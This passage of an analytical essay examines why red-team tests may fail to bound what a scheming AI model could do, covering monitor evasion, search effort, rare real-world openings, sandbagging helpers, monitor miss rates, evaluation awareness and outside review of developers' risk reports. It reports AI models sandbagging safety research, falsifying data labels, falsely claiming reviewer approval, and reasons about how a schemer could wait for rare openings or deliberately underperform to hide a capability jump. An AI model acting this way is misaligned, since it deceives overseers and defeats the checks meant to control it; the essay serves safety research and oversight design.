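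A mismatch can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher who worked inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could take notes and brainstorm in private, which a model can't do if it must write out its reasoning to do difficult work. METR judged that monitors covering the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

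That reassurance holds only while models need readable reasoning. If they learn to do more of their thinking privately, the researcher's success will better indicate what the models could do.

### Limits on effort

A red team works for as long as someone pays it. Imagine that the payroll review has one serious weakness, which a skilled searcher would need 2,000 hours on average to find, with the same chance in every hour. Five people working full time for three weeks put in 600 hours, so their chance of finding it is

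$$1 - e^{-600/2000} \approx 26\%$$

The team would report finding nothing about three times in four. If copies of the agent spent 10,000 hours on the same search, they would find the weakness more than 99% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and a search that involved trying things out could attract attention. Reading and thinking attract much less attention, and an agent does plenty of both in its ordinary work.

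The company could get some idea of what a longer search would find by recording when the team found each weakness. If the team was still finding new ones in the last week, three weeks was too short.

### Options that a test leaves out

The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers would have it. After some agents used that access against real people, the institute tightened its controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were sensible, but they leave an agent in a test with fewer of the options it might have in real use. When an option is missing from the test, the agent's failure to misuse it is not evidence that it would refrain in real use.

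A developer can allow trusted people riskier options than it would allow an untrusted model, but only for a limited number of sessions. Perhaps one session in a million offers an unusual opening, such as a temporary fault in the rules about who can install software. A red team that works through 1,000 sessions has about a 0.1% chance of encountering one. A model used in a billion sessions would encounter about a thousand, and if it were scheming, it could wait for those and behave well in the rest. Some of these openings might also be so hard to fake that they would convince the model it was not in a test.

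### Helpers that hold back

Red teams often use AI systems to search code or suggest ideas, and under the stand-in argument, that help is part of the team's ability. But these systems may help less than they appear to. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of GPT-6 Astra sandbagging safety research, and argues that models in recent cases of this general kind have not shown the motives of a typical malicious schemer. Whatever the helper's motive, if it finds a weakness and doesn't report it, the team fails and the company wrongly concludes that its review is strong.

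A weaker model that the company trusts is less likely to hold back, but it may also lack skill at reading small cues, which is what the human red team needed help with. Planting a known weakness can test the human red team's effort, but it is a less reliable test of a capable model, which might recognise the planted weakness and report only that one.

### A miss rate describes a pairing

A count of failed attempts can mislead even when it is accurate. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reported in November that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful test attacks, depending on how the testers had prepared them. Such a score therefore describes how a monitor performs against a particular adversary.

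A developer that quoted only the lowest figure would understate the most successful adversary's chances by a factor of more than 100. Even the highest figure isn't an upper bound, since another adversary might prepare better. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the red team's skill. If one company's monitor misses 2% of attempts and another's misses 5%, the company reporting 5% may have the better monitor and a much better red team. Both companies should describe the adversary alongside the score, and preferably report scores against several adversaries of different skill.

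### When the bound expires

Even if the company avoids all these problems, its bound holds only while the red team is a better strategist than the model. Scores on assigned tasks can't show when that stops being true. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities, but found that it would need more hard tasks to set one. On a separate open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A model can therefore exceed what a task benchmark can measure and still have weak judgement elsewhere. Neither result shows how the model would compare with a red team at getting something past a reviewer.

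Other signs bear more directly on the comparison, although each could mislead:

| Sign | What would suggest that the bound is ending | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results when the team and the model attempt the same exercises | The team's lead shrinks with each version | The model may hold back |
| Tests of separate components, such as modelling an overseer | Several approach the team's level | A model may have the components but combine them badly |
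| Misconduct caught in real use | Attempts become more careful, or rarer | Rarer attempts may also mean a better-behaved model |
| The team's own reliance on AI | The people can't keep up without the newest models | They may simply find the tools convenient |

Testing the component abilities separately is worthwhile because overall success can rise much faster than any one of them. If an attempt requires four independent abilities and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds in about 6% of attempts. If each ability rises to 90%, it succeeds in about 66%. Someone who tracked only complete attempts would see little success for a long time and then a sharp rise.

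A steady decline in the team's lead would give the company time to prepare. If the lead is 200 Elo points and each version gains about 40, the company has roughly five versions' notice. A single version that gained 250 points would overtake the team without that notice.

Competence on assigned tasks can increase in large steps. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It made those observations on 23 September, about three weeks after the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. This isn't evidence of an equal step in strategic capability, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, doesn't rule one out. It lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

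A cautious company would stop relying on the red team before the team's lead fell below the largest gain that one new version might bring, but nobody knows how large that gain could be. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the group has made scheming evaluations its second priority because these evaluations can't show what the next generation of models will do. The group now concentrates on how trends such as longer reinforcement learning tasks shape behaviour.

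A sudden jump in strategic ability is harder to forecast than to detect by testing. The company could repeat the comparison with every new version before giving it any access, and would see the jump if the model did its best. But a model that has just become a better strategist than its testers is unusually well placed to hide the jump by deliberately underperforming.

### Evidence about training and propensity

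Once a red team can no longer bound what a model could do, a developer needs better evidence about whether the model would try. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published in October, sets out four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence if they are to continue safely. The claims concern attempts by a model to subvert the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

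1. **Training:** nothing in the model's training encouraged subversion.
2. **Testing:** strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. **Internal use:** the model never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. **Detection:** if the model reasoned about subversion, its overseers would find out.

The training claim draws on evidence that a red team doesn't provide. Apollo Research proposes training-run assessments, in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data, its reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. An assessor might discover that the payroll agent often earned reward for repairs that only appeared to work. An early version might also openly show a tendency that a later version had learned to hide. The payroll company can't see any of this, so it would have to rely on the developer or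 an assessor.

Nobody yet knows how well the approach works in practice. Apollo Research announced on 16 November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining all four areas. Existing evidence already shows that the claims will be hard to support.

Even without directly rewarding subversion, a developer could encourage something close to it. The pilot's announcement cites joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Such a model hasn't necessarily subverted anyone, but its training has given it an incentive to do so.

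Good test results can also be weak evidence. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs when Apollo Research tested it, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days to test it. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Anthropic's results have a similar gap. Its audit of Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without one, outsiders can't tell how likely a schemer would have been to pass, so they can't judge the value of a clean record.

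The claim about internal use is demanding because it contains the word "never". *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. For example, agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Cutting corners like this is different from subverting a developer's control over its models, but a developer would have to tell the two apart in an enormous volume of records. Even if it examined a random sample of a million sessions and found no attempt at subversion, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about three per million, or 3,000 in a billion sessions.

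That calculation also assumes that the developer would recognise an attempt, which is the most vulnerable part of Apollo's approach. Records of internal use and many test results are convincing only if overseers can follow what the model was doing and why. If agents keep getting harder to monitor, as Taylor and colleagues reported in December, the claims about testing and internal use will weaken along with the claim about detection. Evidence about training would be less affected, but assessors also read the model's reasoning to find out what it learned.

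### Outside review of developers' reports

Developers have a commercial interest in concluding that their models are safe, which is a good reason to have someone else check the argument. Anthropic's August report builds its case on misalignment from eight claims. It starts by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Much of the case therefore depends on Anthropic's judgements about the models' abilities and motives.

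Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Even an unused veto makes a favourable review less informative, because readers can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have appeared. METR expects different terms in future. It already had better terms for its review of the section on automated research, where it saw extensive non-public data and could disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

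Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with a developer in public. Anthropic argued in its February report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low. Its September system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

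*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit.

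METR's criticism of the February report suggests that these ties don't prevent it from disagreeing. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR can say that an argument is inadequate, but it can't stop Anthropic from acting on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own plans, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

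Giving reviewers more authority would not solve the measurement problem. A reviewer with the power to halt a release could insist on caution, but if nobody can tell whether the model has become a better strategist than the people testing it, the reviewer would still lack the evidence to say when the release was safe.

### Deferring to trusted AI systems

If people can no longer judge whether a very capable system is safe, they might rely on another AI system to judge for them. Anthropic's August report includes a modest version of this, in which Claude reviews the company's misalignment assessment.

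Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a much fuller version, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The author expects control to become infeasible once systems are capable enough. The essay recommends deferring first to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because less capable systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. If the first systems are trustworthy and wise enough, they should make the next generation more so. The author tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that such systems, given a good start, would manage the risks successfully, even with only about a month's lead over outside threats.

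That estimate doesn't cover the danger the red team was there to test for. The essay mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, though it acknowledges that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. If the trusted system turned out to be a schemer, people would have given it the decisions their safeguards were meant to protect. So deference can't replace evidence of trustworthiness, which would probably have to come from training and propensity and would have the weaknesses described above.

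Developers could try to collect the evidence early. They could choose an adviser weak enough for a red team to bound its capabilities, examine it thoroughly, and then have it assess a slightly stronger system. Errors would still build up along a chain of advisers, as they do in nested oversight. Developers could also defer to advisers on some tasks while keeping control over others, and Redwood Research expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference.

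The greater difficulty is timing. Redwood Research wants the first adviser to be good at anticipating safety problems and making strategic decisions under deep uncertainty with little feedback. Those abilities overlap heavily with the ones that would make it a capable schemer, so by the time a system is good enough to defer to, it may already be too good at strategy for a red team to bound what it could do.
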